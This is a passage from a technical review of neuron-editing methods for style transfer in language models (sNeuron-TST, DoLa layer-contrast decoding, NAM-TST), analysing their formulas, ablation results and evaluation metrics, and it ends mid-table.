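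The toy layer in the first section suggests a broader cause, since zeroing a neuron there also raised the score of a word that was wrong for the sentence. The deactivated neurons were selected for high activations, so zero is an unusual value for them, and every later layer receives a state unlike those that occurred in training. If the model then produces an odd word, it predicts the next word from text that includes it.

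The four-way test gives some support to both explanations. In all four directions, deactivating both sets of neurons produced lower perplexity than deactivating the target set alone, even though it removed more neurons. An imbalance between the styles therefore seems to cause some of the damage. But perplexity was still higher than when only the source set was deactivated, so restoring the balance does not repair everything.

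Deactivation may also lose part of the content, and Kong and colleagues argue that it often does. They did not test this themselves, because they copied the sNeuron-TST scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the method.

### How DoLa compares two layers

For the second step, Lai and colleagues adapt DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers"), which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed to reduce factual errors. In their example, a model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability throughout the layers, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the later ones. Favouring words whose probability rises in the later layers should therefore make the correct answer more likely.

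DoLa first reads a prediction from an intermediate layer. It takes the running state $x_j$ after layer $j$ and puts it into the softmax formula from the first section in place of the final state, which gives a distribution $q_j$ over the next word. It does this for a set of candidate layers and measures how far each distribution is from the final one, $q_N$. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $r = (q_N + q_j)/2$:

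$$\mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w q_N(w)\log\frac{q_N(w)}{r(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w q_j(w)\log\frac{q_j(w)}{r(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. DoLa selects the candidate layer with the largest divergence, here called $m$, and repeats the selection for each new token. It then scores every word by how much its probability has grown between layer $m$ and the end:

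$$F(w) = \begin{cases}\log \dfrac{q_N(w)}{q_m(w)} & \text{if } q_N(w) \ge \alpha \max_{w'} q_N(w')\\[6pt] -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A softmax turns these scores into the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. The condition on the right excludes any word whose final probability is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the top word's. Chuang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. The condition comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which compared a large model with a smaller one instead of comparing two layers.

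Lai and colleagues mainly changed how DoLa selects its candidate layers. DoLa divides the network into two to four blocks of layers and uses a validation set to choose which block supplies the candidates. In a 32-layer model, the candidates are the even-numbered layers of either the lower or the upper half. Lai and colleagues instead use only the last four layers before the output, where their style neurons are concentrated.

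### A worked example

Suppose the edited model is rewriting "Sorry about that." in a formal style and has written "I". It could continue with "am", an ordinary function word, or with the more formal "apologize". A third candidate, the rare word "abase", hardly fits. Assume every other word has a final probability below 0.04.

| | "am" | "apologize" | "abase" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at layer $m$ | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
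| Probability at the final layer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Ratio | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Contrast and threshold (DoLa) | 14.3% | 85.7% | 0% |
| Contrast alone, these three words only | 3.7% | 22.2% | 74.1% |
| Threshold alone | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |

The highest final probability is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.04, which excludes "abase". The other two words have ratios of 1 and 6, which give probabilities of 1/7 and 6/7. Without the threshold, "abase" would easily get the highest probability, because a word whose probability grows twentyfold has a high ratio even if its final probability is still tiny.

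The threshold also protects words that the model predicts with high confidence. If a word has a probability of 0.95 at both layers, its ratio is only about 1, but no other word can reach the threshold of 0.095, so it remains the only candidate. The threshold guarantees this only when the top word's probability is above about 0.91. "Am", with a probability of 0.40, remains a candidate but loses most of its share to "apologize".

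### The contrast favours late style words

Lai and colleagues introduce this decoding step to restore fluency after deactivation. They argue that words whose probability stays steady across the layers are mostly function words, and the method keeps these. The probability of target-style words, they argue, rises sharply in the last few layers because the source-style neurons are off. In their example, contrasting the layers lowers the probability of "poor", and the output becomes "Neither dish was prepared with quality veggies."

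The formula favors a word whose probability jumps late, rather than restraining it. In the worked example, "apologize" rises from 0.30 to 0.86 and the steady function word falls from 0.40 to 0.14. The contrast could lower "poor" if its probability had grown less than that of "quality", or if it fell below the threshold, but in neither case would the jump be the reason.

Substituting the definition of $q_j$ into the score shows why. Leaving out the normalisation that real models apply to the state, the probability of a word that passes the threshold is

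$$\hat p(w) \propto \exp\big(e_w \cdot (x_N - x_m)\big)$$

The difference $x_N - x_m$ is the sum of what the layers after $m$ added to the running state. The contrast therefore ranks the words that pass the threshold only by what these last few layers added. The support a word had gathered by layer $m$ affects only whether it passes the threshold. Deactivating source-style neurons in these last layers directly changes their additions, which determine the ranking.

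On this reading, the second step should mainly strengthen the style edit, and any improvement in fluency needs another explanation.

### The missing threshold factor

Lai and colleagues print the plausibility rule without the factor $\alpha$. Their version admits a word only if $q_N(w) \ge \max_{w'} q_N(w')$, which is true only of the most probable word, barring ties. *Contrastive Decoding* notes that the contrast has no effect when only one candidate is left. Taken literally, the rule would always pick "am" in the example above, and the second step would reduce to greedy decoding, which always takes the final layer's top word.

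Lai, Hangya and Fraser almost certainly ran a different decoding rule from the one printed in *sNeuron TST*. Under the printed rule, the choice of layers to compare would make no difference, yet changing the candidate layers moved their toxic-to-neutral accuracy by six points. The page for their released code describes this stage only as "Generate with Dola", which suggests that they kept DoLa's usual threshold of 0.1. The published conference version contains the same printed rule, so anyone who implements the method from the paper alone would get a different method from the one they ran.

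### What each step adds to style accuracy

An ablation, which turns the steps on and off separately, gives these style accuracies on toxicity and authorship.

| Steps used | Toxic to neutral | Neutral to toxic | Shakespeare to modern | Modern to Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.67 | 29.04 | 63.80 | 43.80 |
| Deactivation only | 52.63 | 31.07 | 68.39 | 44.71 |
| Decoding only | 46.82 | 28.31 | 63.23 | 43.16 |
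| Both | 55.36 | 31.98 | 73.40 | 45.14 |

Deactivation helped in every direction. When Lai and colleagues used the new decoding alone, it lowered accuracy slightly, but it raised accuracy when combined with deactivation. Adding the two separate effects to the baseline would predict a score of 51.78 for toxic to neutral, but the combination scored 55.36. For Shakespeare to modern, the prediction was 67.82 and the score was 73.40.

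One would expect this pattern if the contrast amplifies whatever the last layers add. In the unedited model, those additions are no more likely to favour the target style than the source style, so strengthening them achieves little. Once the source-style neurons are off, more of the words that gain probability in the last layers are in the target style. Lai and colleagues similarly argue that decoding alone fails because the unedited model doesn't produce the target words effectively, which leaves little difference between the layers to exploit. That account fits amplification much better than it fits their argument about fluency.

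The gain from decoding was also uneven. Over the twelve directions, the full method scored an average of 2.0 points higher than deactivation did in the overlap experiment. Two directions, toxic to neutral and Shakespeare to modern, account for about two thirds of the total gain, and accuracy fell in two others.

### What lowers the perplexity

The ablation does not include perplexities, although the second step was added to improve fluency. Readers have to infer that step's effect on fluency by comparing the four-way test with the paper's main results. The two experiments have identical scores for the unedited model, so they probably used the same test sentences.

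| Transfer | Unedited | Source neurons off | Full method | Change from new decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 92.53 | 104.17 | 90.79 | −12.8% |
| Formal to informal | 87.69 | 96.83 | 81.46 | −15.9% |
| Impolite to polite | 105.35 | 127.26 | 104.92 | −17.6% |
| Polite to impolite | 92.34 | 105.12 | 83.36 | −20.7% |

The repair lowered perplexity substantially in all four directions, to below that of the unedited model, with no loss of style accuracy. It seems to work on this measure, even though the explanation for it doesn't hold up.

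The threshold is a more likely cause than the contrast. Many systems generate text by sampling: they draw each word at random according to its probability, so they occasionally draw an unlikely one. In the worked example, words other than "am" and "apologize" together have 30% of the final probability, and the threshold removes them all. This would make the text less surprising to GPT-2 even without any comparison between layers.

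Methods that try to stop models that take both images and text from describing objects that aren't in the picture usually include *Contrastive Decoding*'s threshold. According to *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), the threshold makes sampling close to greedy decoding, and this contributes heavily to the improvements that researchers had credited to the contrast. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) sampled with the threshold but without the contrast, and found that the answers grew steadily more similar to those from greedy decoding as the threshold became stricter.

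Lai and colleagues don't specify how they generated text in the other conditions, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened in sNeuron-TST. If they used greedy decoding throughout, the threshold alone would have changed nothing, and the fall in perplexity must have come from the contrast or from some other setting.

One such setting is a repetition penalty. Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences, so they lowered the scores of words already in the text. Common implementations also penalize words in the prompt, which here includes the sentence to be rewritten. If Lai and colleagues kept the penalty, it would have discouraged the model from copying the input. But the penalty alone can't explain much of the gain in style accuracy, because the decoding-only condition would then have improved too.

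DoLa's own fluency test doesn't settle the matter either. Chuang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the grammar and cohesion of answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, ignoring factual accuracy. DoLa raised the average rating from 6.44 to 6.96 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 7.06 to 7.98 for the 13-billion-parameter version, but made almost no difference for the largest (8.04 and 8.01). This is evidence that the complete procedure needn't harm fluency in an unedited model. But Chuang and colleagues apparently sampled these answers, so the ratings combine the effects of the contrast and the threshold.

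Lai and colleagues tried two other decoding methods on the edited model, nucleus sampling and contrastive search. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top words whose combined probability reaches a given threshold, here 95%. Contrastive search chooses among likely words, penalising those whose internal representation is too similar to the preceding text, and doesn't compare layers despite its name.

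| Decoding after deactivation | Toxic to neutral | Shakespeare to modern | Polite to impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 50.55 | 72.79 | 21.70 |
| Contrastive search | 54.05 | 72.18 | 22.62 |
| Layer contrast | 55.36 | 73.40 | 23.27 |

The layer contrast had the highest accuracy in all twelve directions, but its average lead over contrastive search was only 1.5 points. In the Shakespeare-to-modern direction, either alternative provides most of the improvement over the 68.39 from deactivation in the ablation. Lai and colleagues again report only style accuracy for this comparison. To find out what repairs the fluency, they would need to compare the perplexity of text generated from the edited model with greedy decoding, with the threshold alone, and with the full contrast.

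### Late layers against early layers

Lai and colleagues also compared contrasting with the last four layers to contrasting with early layers, which they take to be DoLa's choice. Toxic-to-neutral accuracy was 55.36 with the late layers and 49.25 with the early ones. In the ten directions that don't involve authorship, the late layers scored 1.6 to 6.6 points higher. If the source-style neurons were off in both conditions, as seems likely, contrasting with early layers was worse than not contrasting, since its scores in those ten directions were all below the deactivation scores from the overlap experiment.

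They conclude that the last layers are the right ones because style is processed there, but early layers' predictions may also be too uninformative to be useful for comparison. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined DoLa on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model used here, with 1,000 trivia questions. The distribution at DoLa's chosen layer had an average entropy of 11.75, close to the maximum of 11.76 for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The average at the final layer was 1.37. On average, the two layers shared fewer than one of their 25 most probable tokens.

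If $q_m$ is almost the same for every word, dividing by it changes almost nothing, so the "contrast" does little more than apply a threshold that removes improbable words from the final layer's distribution. A late layer makes sharper predictions, and dividing by them can change the ranking of words, whatever the task.

Selecting a layer for each token may also be unnecessary. In the one example for which Lai and colleagues print the distances, the earliest of the last four layers is the furthest from the final layer for all 22 tokens. Yu and colleagues found the same tendency in DoLa, which consistently chose layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the network and layer 0 when they were the lower half. The choice did vary in the older LLaMA-7B that Chuang and colleagues studied, where layer 0 was furthest for 76% of ordinary tokens but only 36% of tokens in names. With LLaMA-3,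 always comparing with the fourth-last layer would probably give much the same output as sNeuron-TST's search.

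## What the six-task test shows about style, fluency and meaning

Lai et al. compared the full method, which switches off source-style neurons and applies the layer contrast, with four baselines. One was unedited LLaMA-3, and the other three switched off neurons chosen by the rules of Tang et al., Tan et al. and Kojima et al., without the layer contrast. Every system received the same zero-shot prompt, an instruction with no worked examples. The main test used the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 in all twelve directions, with between 500 and 2,000 test sentences depending on the dataset. A second test used the 70-billion-parameter version.

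The results date from 2024 and show where the approach began, which is not necessarily the best it can do.

All the scores are automatic. Lai and colleagues report no human evaluation, so the only direct evidence of how readers would judge the rewrites is a handful of printed examples. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter results, with the plain model's score first in each cell and the edited model's second.

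| Transfer | Style accuracy (%) | Perplexity | LaBSE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.00 → 80.80 | 92.53 → 90.79 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| Formal to informal | 11.20 → 14.40 | 87.69 → 81.46 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Toxic to neutral | 47.67 → 55.36 | 113.84 → 85.65 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Neutral to toxic | 29.04 → 31.98 | 191.30 → 172.26 | 0.86 → 0.81 |
| Democratic to Republican | 35.50 → 37.81 | 88.22 → 85.28 | 0.86 → 0.84 |
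| Republican to Democratic | 48.20 → 50.30 | 68.49 → 66.68 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Impolite to polite | 79.50 → 80.63 | 105.35 → 104.92 | 0.72 → 0.69 |
| Polite to impolite | 14.80 → 23.27 | 92.34 → 83.36 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Shakespeare to modern | 63.80 → 73.40 | 197.62 → 151.71 | 0.86 → 0.84 |
| Modern to Shakespeare | 43.80 → 45.14 | 136.03 → 134.86 | 0.70 → 0.54 |
| Positive to negative | 76.40 → 77.93 | 177.01 → 174.46 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
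| Negative to positive | 52.80 → 54.73 | 125.98 → 110.48 | 0.76 → 0.64 |

### Small gains in style, with three exceptions

Style accuracy rose in all twelve directions, by 3.6 points on average. If the edit did nothing and the directions were independent, all twelve would rise only about once in 4,096 tries, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

Most of the gains are small. Toxic to neutral, polite to impolite and Shakespeare to modern account for 60% of the total gain, and the other nine directions average 1.9 points. The smallest gain, 0.8 points for informal to formal, is four sentences out of 500. Individually, only the three large gains are clearly bigger than sampling error. The comparison also favours the edited model a little, because Lai and colleagues used validation data to choose how many neurons to rank, while the plain model had one fixed prompt and no tuning.

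Two of the rival selection rules scored higher than the full method in two directions. From Democratic to Republican, the entropy rule scored 40.90 and Tan's frequency rule 38.80, against 37.81 for the full method. From positive to negative, they scored 78.90 and 79.20, against 77.93.

On the 70-billion-parameter model, the full method came first in all twelve directions and beat the unedited model by 4.9 points on average. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters without any edit added only 0.9 points on average, and the edited small model beat the unedited large one in ten directions. The larger model can presumably write better formal or modern English, so something other than ability seems to be lowering the unedited models' scores. Copying, the prompt and the classifiers are possible causes.

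Some of the accuracies don't correspond to a whole number of sentences at the stated test sizes. For example, 45.14% of 500 is 225.7, and 37.81% of 1,000 is 378.1. The plain model's scores do, except on toxicity. The edited model's figures may be averages over several runs, or Lai and colleagues may have dropped unusable outputs before scoring, but they mention neither. Dropping outputs could by itself raise accuracy if most of them were failures.

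### Lower perplexity in every direction

The full method's perplexity was also lower than the plain model's in all twelve directions, by 0.4% (impolite to polite) to 25% (toxic to neutral). It wasn't always the lowest of the five systems. From positive to negative, the three rival rules scored between 151 and 155, compared with 174.46 for the full method and 177.01 for the plain model. Those three systems only switched neurons off, so deactivation doesn't always raise perplexity, as measured by GPT-2, though it did in all four directions of the separate test on formality and politeness.

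Part of the improvement in perplexity probably reflects the change in style. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so it assigns higher perplexity to Elizabethan English than to modern English. A system that modernises more of its Shakespeare will therefore get a lower perplexity even if it writes no better than before. The Shakespeare-to-modern direction had the second-largest fall in perplexity.

The same may also apply to toxic to neutral, where ordinary words replace misspelt insults, but the evidence is less clear. When the plain model went from neutral to toxic, the classifier labelled only 29% of its outputs as toxic, yet their perplexity was 191.30, compared with 113.84 for its attempts at neutral text, so toxic wording can't be the main reason for high perplexity on this dataset.

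### Three measures of meaning that disagree

Lai and colleagues name LaBSE similarity as their primary measure of content preservation, but the content scores in their main table exactly match an appendix block from a different embedding model, one trained on paraphrases. Scores from the two models lead to different conclusions.

On the paraphrase measure, the edited model scores about the same as the plain one on average, but lower in nine of the twelve directions. The averages are close because of one direction, formal to informal, where the score rises 11.6 points, from 74.71 for the plain model to 86.28 for the edited one. LaBSE shows no such gain (0.90 against 0.89). Without that direction, the edited model is 1.1 points worse on average.

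On LaBSE, the edited model scores lower in all twelve directions. Most losses are between 0.01 and 0.05, but the score falls from 0.70 to 0.54 for modern to Shakespeare and from 0.76 to 0.64 for negative to positive.

The edited model also leads in eight directions on BLEURT, a similarity score trained on human ratings, including the two directions with the largest LaBSE losses, but the BLEURT figures look unreliable. The plain model's polite-to-impolite outputs score only 0.040, close to the bottom of the table, although a third of them are exact copies of the input and their LaBSE similarity is 0.92. A mix-up between columns would explain this, since the same model scores 0.625 in the opposite direction, where the three rival rules score about 0.1.

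The paper's introduction states that the method preserves the original meaning, but its appendix states that it does so less well than the baselines.

### Whether copying explains the loss

Lai, Hangya and Fraser reply that copying inflates similarity. When they asked plain LLaMA-3 to make polite sentences impolite, 34% of its outputs were identical to the input. An exact copy has a cosine similarity of 1, so a system's score rises when it fails to change a sentence. They also argue that even a good rewrite can score badly, as the apology example did at 0.447.

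Their own results support the first reply. The rule adapted from Kojima and colleagues changed style least, with the lowest style accuracy of the five systems in eleven directions. It also appeared to preserve meaning best, with the highest or joint-highest LaBSE similarity in ten.

A rough calculation shows how much copying could explain. If a share $c$ of the plain model's outputs are copies and its average similarity is $s$, the remaining outputs average

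$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

For polite to impolite, $c$ is 0.34 and $s$ is 0.92, so the sentences that the plain model did rewrite average 0.88. The edited model scored 0.90 overall, and a lower copy rate could account for the whole 0.02 drop from 0.92.

The same argument fails for the two large losses. Copying alone could explain the fall from 0.76 to 0.64 in negative to positive only if the plain model copied a third of its inputs and the edited model copied none. An unchanged negative sentence rarely counts as positive, so almost all of the plain model's 52.8% accuracy would come from the other two thirds, and about 79% of those rewrites would have succeeded. If the edited model rewrote every sentence equally well, it would also score about 79%, but it scored 54.7%. For modern to Shakespeare, the same calculation gives 67%, but the edited model scored 45.1%.

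In these two directions, the edited model's outputs moved much further from the source but gained very little of the target style, as one would expect if the model were losing meaning. Another possibility is that outputs already in the target style became more strongly so, which a yes-or-no classifier can't detect. Lai and colleagues found that their method copies less than the plain model, but they measured this only for formal to informal, polite to impolite and neutral to toxic.

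The printed examples also suggest real losses. Given a complaint about a dry slice, the plain model repeated the sentence word for word, which would score high on any similarity measure. The edited model reversed the sentiment, as the task requires, so its low similarity is not a fault, but its output, "The slice was moist and taste good", is ungrammatical.

In the other two examples, the plain model's rewrite is better than the edited model's, although Lai and colleagues chose these cases to show the method working. Given "It's hot, open the window", the plain model just added "please". The edited model wrote "Do you mind if I open the window?", which leaves out the heat and changes who is to open the window. The other example is an informal message about exams that begins "i don't know", a remark the plain model kept and the edited model dropped.

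### Why some directions are so much harder

The edited model succeeds on about 80% of sentences when the target is polite and 23% when it is impolite. Lai and colleagues' discussion gives the impolite figure as "only about 12%", which matches neither the plain model's 14.80% nor the edited model's 23.27%. They attribute such gaps to training data that contains far more polite, neutral and formal text than text in the opposite styles, and to language models' tendency to give safe responses.

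Safety training could plausibly explain the gaps for toxicity and politeness, because a model may refuse or soften those requests. It can't explain the gap for formality, because casual English isn't unsafe. That gap is the widest, with the plain model scoring 80% in one direction and 11% in the other. For sentiment, the plain model turned positive sentences negative 76% of the time and negative ones positive only 53% of the time, which is the opposite of what we would expect if, as is supposed, it has seen more positive text than negative.

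Copying explains only part of the gap. In the polite-to-impolite task, 34% of the plain model's outputs were copies, but even among the rest, only 22% succeeded.

A simpler explanation for four of the six pairs is that LLaMA-3 tends to reword text into tidy, courteous, modern English by default, so a target style close to that is easy to reach. The classifiers may add to the effect. A formality classifier that labels any correctly spelt sentence as formal would produce high scores for informal-to-formal transfer and low scores for the reverse. Lai and colleagues don't report running each classifier on the original source sentences, which would show how often an input already counts as the target style.

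The method clearly narrowed the gap between the easier and harder directions only for politeness, from 65 points to 57. It widened the gap for toxicity, from 19 to 23, and for authorship, from 20 to 28, because the easier direction gained more.

### How far the scores match human judgement

Suppose a classifier mislabels a share $e$ of sentences in either style, and a share $s$ of a model's outputs is truly in the target style. The measured accuracy is then

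$$e + s\,(1 - 2e)$$

With a random error rate of 10%, a true gain of 10 points shows up as 8. Such errors shrink differences between systems but don't create them. A model that never produced an informal sentence would still score 10%, and the plain model's 11.20% on the formal-to-informal task is barely above that.

Systematic errors are more serious, because a method can score higher by producing whatever cue the classifier has learned. Such errors are more likely when the classifier was trained on a different kind of text from the one it scores. For example, Lai and colleagues scored rewritten Yelp reviews with a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews.

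Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, object that the usual detoxification score depends heavily on how one classifier is calibrated and ignores how toxic the input was. They tested a relative score that gives zero to an output more toxic than its input and the maximum to one at least as neutral as a human rewrite. Across 20 systems in nine languages, the relative score agreed with human ratings better than the usual score did in every language except English. ParaDetox is in English, so the plain classifier score may be no worse than the relative one for the toxicity results here.

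*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared all three usual scores with human ratings of individual rewrites. The rewrites came from GPT-3.5, two 7-billion-parameter chat models and some older fine-tuned systems. The table gives each score's correlation with the human ratings for English, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Automatic score | Human rating | Sentiment transfer | Detoxification |
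|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | Style | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Cosine similarity to the input | Content | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | Fluency | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Usual scores combined | Overall | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4 asked for a rating | Overall | 0.73 | 0.65 |

All the usual scores did worse on detoxification than on sentiment. The combined score was useless for detoxification, probably in part because it includes a fluency measure that barely tracks fluency.

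These correlations are for single sentences, but Lai and colleagues report averages over hundreds. Random errors largely cancel in an average, so a weakly correlated score can still rank two systems correctly. Averaging doesn't remove bias, though, and perplexity and similarity each have a bias relevant to this comparison.

GPT-2 assigns the lowest perplexity to common words in common orders, so a rewrite's score improves if it replaces an exact but unusual word with a vague one, or leaves out a name. The threshold in the decoding step could therefore lower perplexity without making the sentences more grammatical.

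Similarity metrics give higher scores to rewrites that copy the source's wording. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) built a test to expose this in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, also titled *Mind the Style Gap*. They rewrote each source sentence twice, once with a heavy change of style but the same content, and once with similar wording but a deliberate error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the faulty version said that the lunch was with the Brazilian first lady. People rated 500 such rewrites for content.

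The cosine similarity between LaBSE embeddings had a correlation of 0.01 with those ratings. On the sentiment examples the correlation was −0.50, so the measure tended to score the rewrite with the error higher. The correlation was 0.29 for BLEURT and 0.82 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Pauli and colleagues prompted for a rating.

That test was designed to be hard for similarity scores. LaBSE cosine did much better on the ordinary outputs of style transfer systems, with an average correlation of 0.62. Pauli and colleagues suspect that this is because successful outputs in those datasets happened to stay close to the source. The comparison between plain and edited LLaMA-3 falls between the two cases, since one system copies more and the other rewords more. LaBSE differences of 0.01 to 0.05 are therefore very weak evidence of lost meaning. The two larger drops are better evidence,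 mainly because style accuracy rose so little in those cases.

Human ratings also have problems. In five of the nine languages that Protasov and colleagues studied, plain similarity between input and output agreed with human content ratings better than their more elaborate measures did. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that annotators may prefer near-copies. If so, a score that rewards copying would match human ratings because both share a bias toward copying. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that people also agree less about style than about content. The literature review in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that human evaluation of style transfer is still not standardised and that only a few automatic measures have been validated against human judgments.

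A language model judge is the most promising replacement, but the choice of model matters a great deal. Mukherjee and colleagues got correlations of only 0.08 and 0.18 for overall quality when they prompted Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-4. Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model of that size on human annotations, and in English it agreed with people better than any other judge they tried on both toxicity and fluency.

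### Judging each output as a whole

Averaging style and meaning scores separately can mislead, even if every score is correct. Suppose two systems each rewrite four sentences, and a judge marks each output 1 or 0 for style and 1 or 0 for meaning.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 and 2 (style, meaning) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Outputs 3 and 4 (style, meaning) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average style | 0.5 | 0.5 |
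| Average meaning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of outputs with both | 0 | 0.5 |

System A copies half its inputs and changes the content of the other half, so it never does the task. System B does the task half the time. Their separate averages for style and meaning are identical. A model that copies some sentences and changes the content of others, as both versions of LLaMA-3 seem to do at times, could get respectable averages in the same way.

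Work on detoxification usually deals with this by multiplying the scores for each output and averaging the products:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{style}_i \times \text{meaning}_i \times \text{fluency}_i$$

Wang (2026) explains in *AMEND* that a weighted sum of scores is unsuitable because a rewrite that changes the topic completely can make up for the lost meaning by being harmless and fluent. Wang's system for ParaDetox sentences therefore rejects any candidate below a set level of meaning preservation or fluency, and only then considers how toxic the rest are.

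The joint score is a product, so a flaw in any of its parts makes it less reliable. The usual version measures fluency by counting the characters a rewrite shares with a human reference. Protasov and colleagues found that it matched human judgments less closely than their two newer versions did in all nine languages. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) uses the same fluency measure and acknowledges that it is coarse.

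Lai and colleagues publish only separate averages, which aren't enough to calculate $J$. Multiplying average style accuracy by average LaBSE similarity gives a crude substitute that would not catch System A. By this measure, the edited 8-billion-parameter model scores higher than the plain one in six directions and lower in three (impolite to polite, modern to Shakespeare and negative to positive). The other three are too close to call after rounding. Toxic to neutral is one of the six that improve, rising from 0.37 to 0.41.

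## Moving neurons towards the target style

Kong and colleagues object to sNeuron-TST because setting a neuron to zero also removes any content it carries. Their method, NAM-TST ("neuron activation modulation"), leaves the neurons on and shifts their activations towards the values they have on target-style text.

Suppose a neuron averages 1.4 on informal text and 0.8 on formal text. Its activation is 2.0 on one informal sentence and 1.0 on another because the sentences are about different things. Deactivation sets both to zero and erases that difference. Adding −0.6, the formal average minus the informal one, gives 1.4 and 0.4. Both values are lower, as in formal text, but still 1.0 apart. *Language Arithmetics* argues that, for languages too, adding to an activation is less destructive than replacing it because the model keeps more of the context.

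Zero is also an arbitrary value. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, the English neurons' average activations on English text were within about half a standard deviation of zero, so zeroing them did no detectable damage to English. Setting them to their average on other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, had the full effect. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, report that ordinary masking gives counterintuitive results for emotion and rhetoric neurons. They weaken the neurons instead.

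The objection is therefore reasonable, but testing it would require silencing and shifting the same units and comparing the outputs. NAM-TST instead edits coordinates of the running state, and only in the last layer.

### The size of the shift

For each selected unit $k$, Kong and colleagues calculate $\Delta a_k$, the target-style activation minus the source-style activation, from 500 sentence pairs. During generation they apply

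$$a_k \leftarrow a_k + \lambda\,\Delta a_k, \qquad \lambda = 5$$

They describe this as aligning the units with the target style, but $\lambda = 1$ would already do that on average. If a unit averages 0.3 on source text and 0.5 on target text, $\lambda = 5$ moves it from 0.3 to 1.3, well past the target average. The shift could be even larger, because their formula for an activation sums over all positions in the sentence. For 20-token sentences, the same unit would have a $\Delta a_k$ of 4 and shift by 20. I assume they divided by the length, though they don't mention it.

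When they raised $\lambda$ on the modern-to-Shakespeare task, style accuracy rose and the BLEURT content score fell by only about 0.01. They don't plot perplexity. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several studies found that stronger steering reduced fluency, and *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) found that perplexity rose with the number of neurons edited.

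There is a simple reason why content might change so little. If the edit applies to the running state after the last layer, as the description suggests, no later layer processes the result. Let $d$ be the vector of differences $\Delta a_k$, with zeros for the units left alone. The score of word $w$ becomes

$$e_w \cdot (x + \lambda d) = e_w \cdot x + \lambda\, e_w \cdot d$$

The second term is the same in every sentence (apart from the effect of normalisation, which the formula again leaves out), so the edit gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. A bonus of 1.5 multiplies a word's weight by about 4.5, which makes the word likely only where the model already gave it a substantial probability. For example, where "kinda" had a probability of 20%, it now has 53%, but where it had 0.01%, it still has less than 0.05%.

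The printed examples fit this description, since much of the new style is in single words such as "kinda", "thee" and "dumb". One negative-to-positive example changes a husband who hated his sandwich into one who got a sandwich, "but he loved it". The "but" makes sense in the unedited model's negative sentence but not in the positive one.

### Units that carry both style and content

Kong and colleagues repeated their gradient analysis on the content-rewriting task and found that about a quarter of the 409 style units were also sensitive to content. They call these units "intertwined".

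This overlap may be weaker evidence about how style and content are related than it seems. Both selections use the same kind of gradient, so a neuron whose gradient is large on any text would tend to be selected both times. Repeating the selection on a third task unrelated to either, such as arithmetic, would show how much overlap to expect from this effect alone.

Because a full shift could change the content, Kong and colleagues multiply the shift of each intertwined unit by a weight:

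$$a_k \leftarrow a_k + \lambda\,\Delta a_k\,N_k, \qquad N_k = \frac{1}{\log_{10}(G_k - G_{\min} + \epsilon)}$$

Here $G_k$ is the unit's gradient in the content task, $G_{\min}$ is the smallest such gradient among the intertwined units, and $\epsilon$ is a constant. The example below uses five units that all start at 0.3 and have $\Delta a_k = 0.2$, so the unweighted shift is 1.0.

| Unit | $G_k - G_{\min} + \epsilon$ | Weight | Shift | New value |
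|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | – | none | +1.00 | 1.30 |
| Intertwined, very sensitive to content | 10,000 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.55 |
| Intertwined, less sensitive | 100 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.80 |
| Intertwined, barely sensitive | 2 | 3.32 | +3.32 | 3.62 |
| Intertwined, least sensitive | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.70 |

Of the first two intertwined units, the one more sensitive to content shifts less, as intended. But the weight reduces the shift only if the quantity inside the logarithm is above 10. Between 1 and 10, the weight enlarges the shift, and below 1 it usually reverses the direction, so the unit moves away from the target style. For the unit with the smallest gradient, that quantity is $\epsilon$, whose value the paper doesn't give. The gradients are sums over the model's billions of parameters, so the quantity may be well above 10 for most units. Setting $\epsilon$ to 10 or more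 would remove the problem.

Kong and colleagues tested the weight on authorship by comparing it with leaving the intertwined units unedited.

| Intertwined units | Modern to Shakespeare: accuracy | BLEURT | Shakespeare to modern: accuracy | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unedited | 69.2 | 0.465 | 80.2 | 0.563 |
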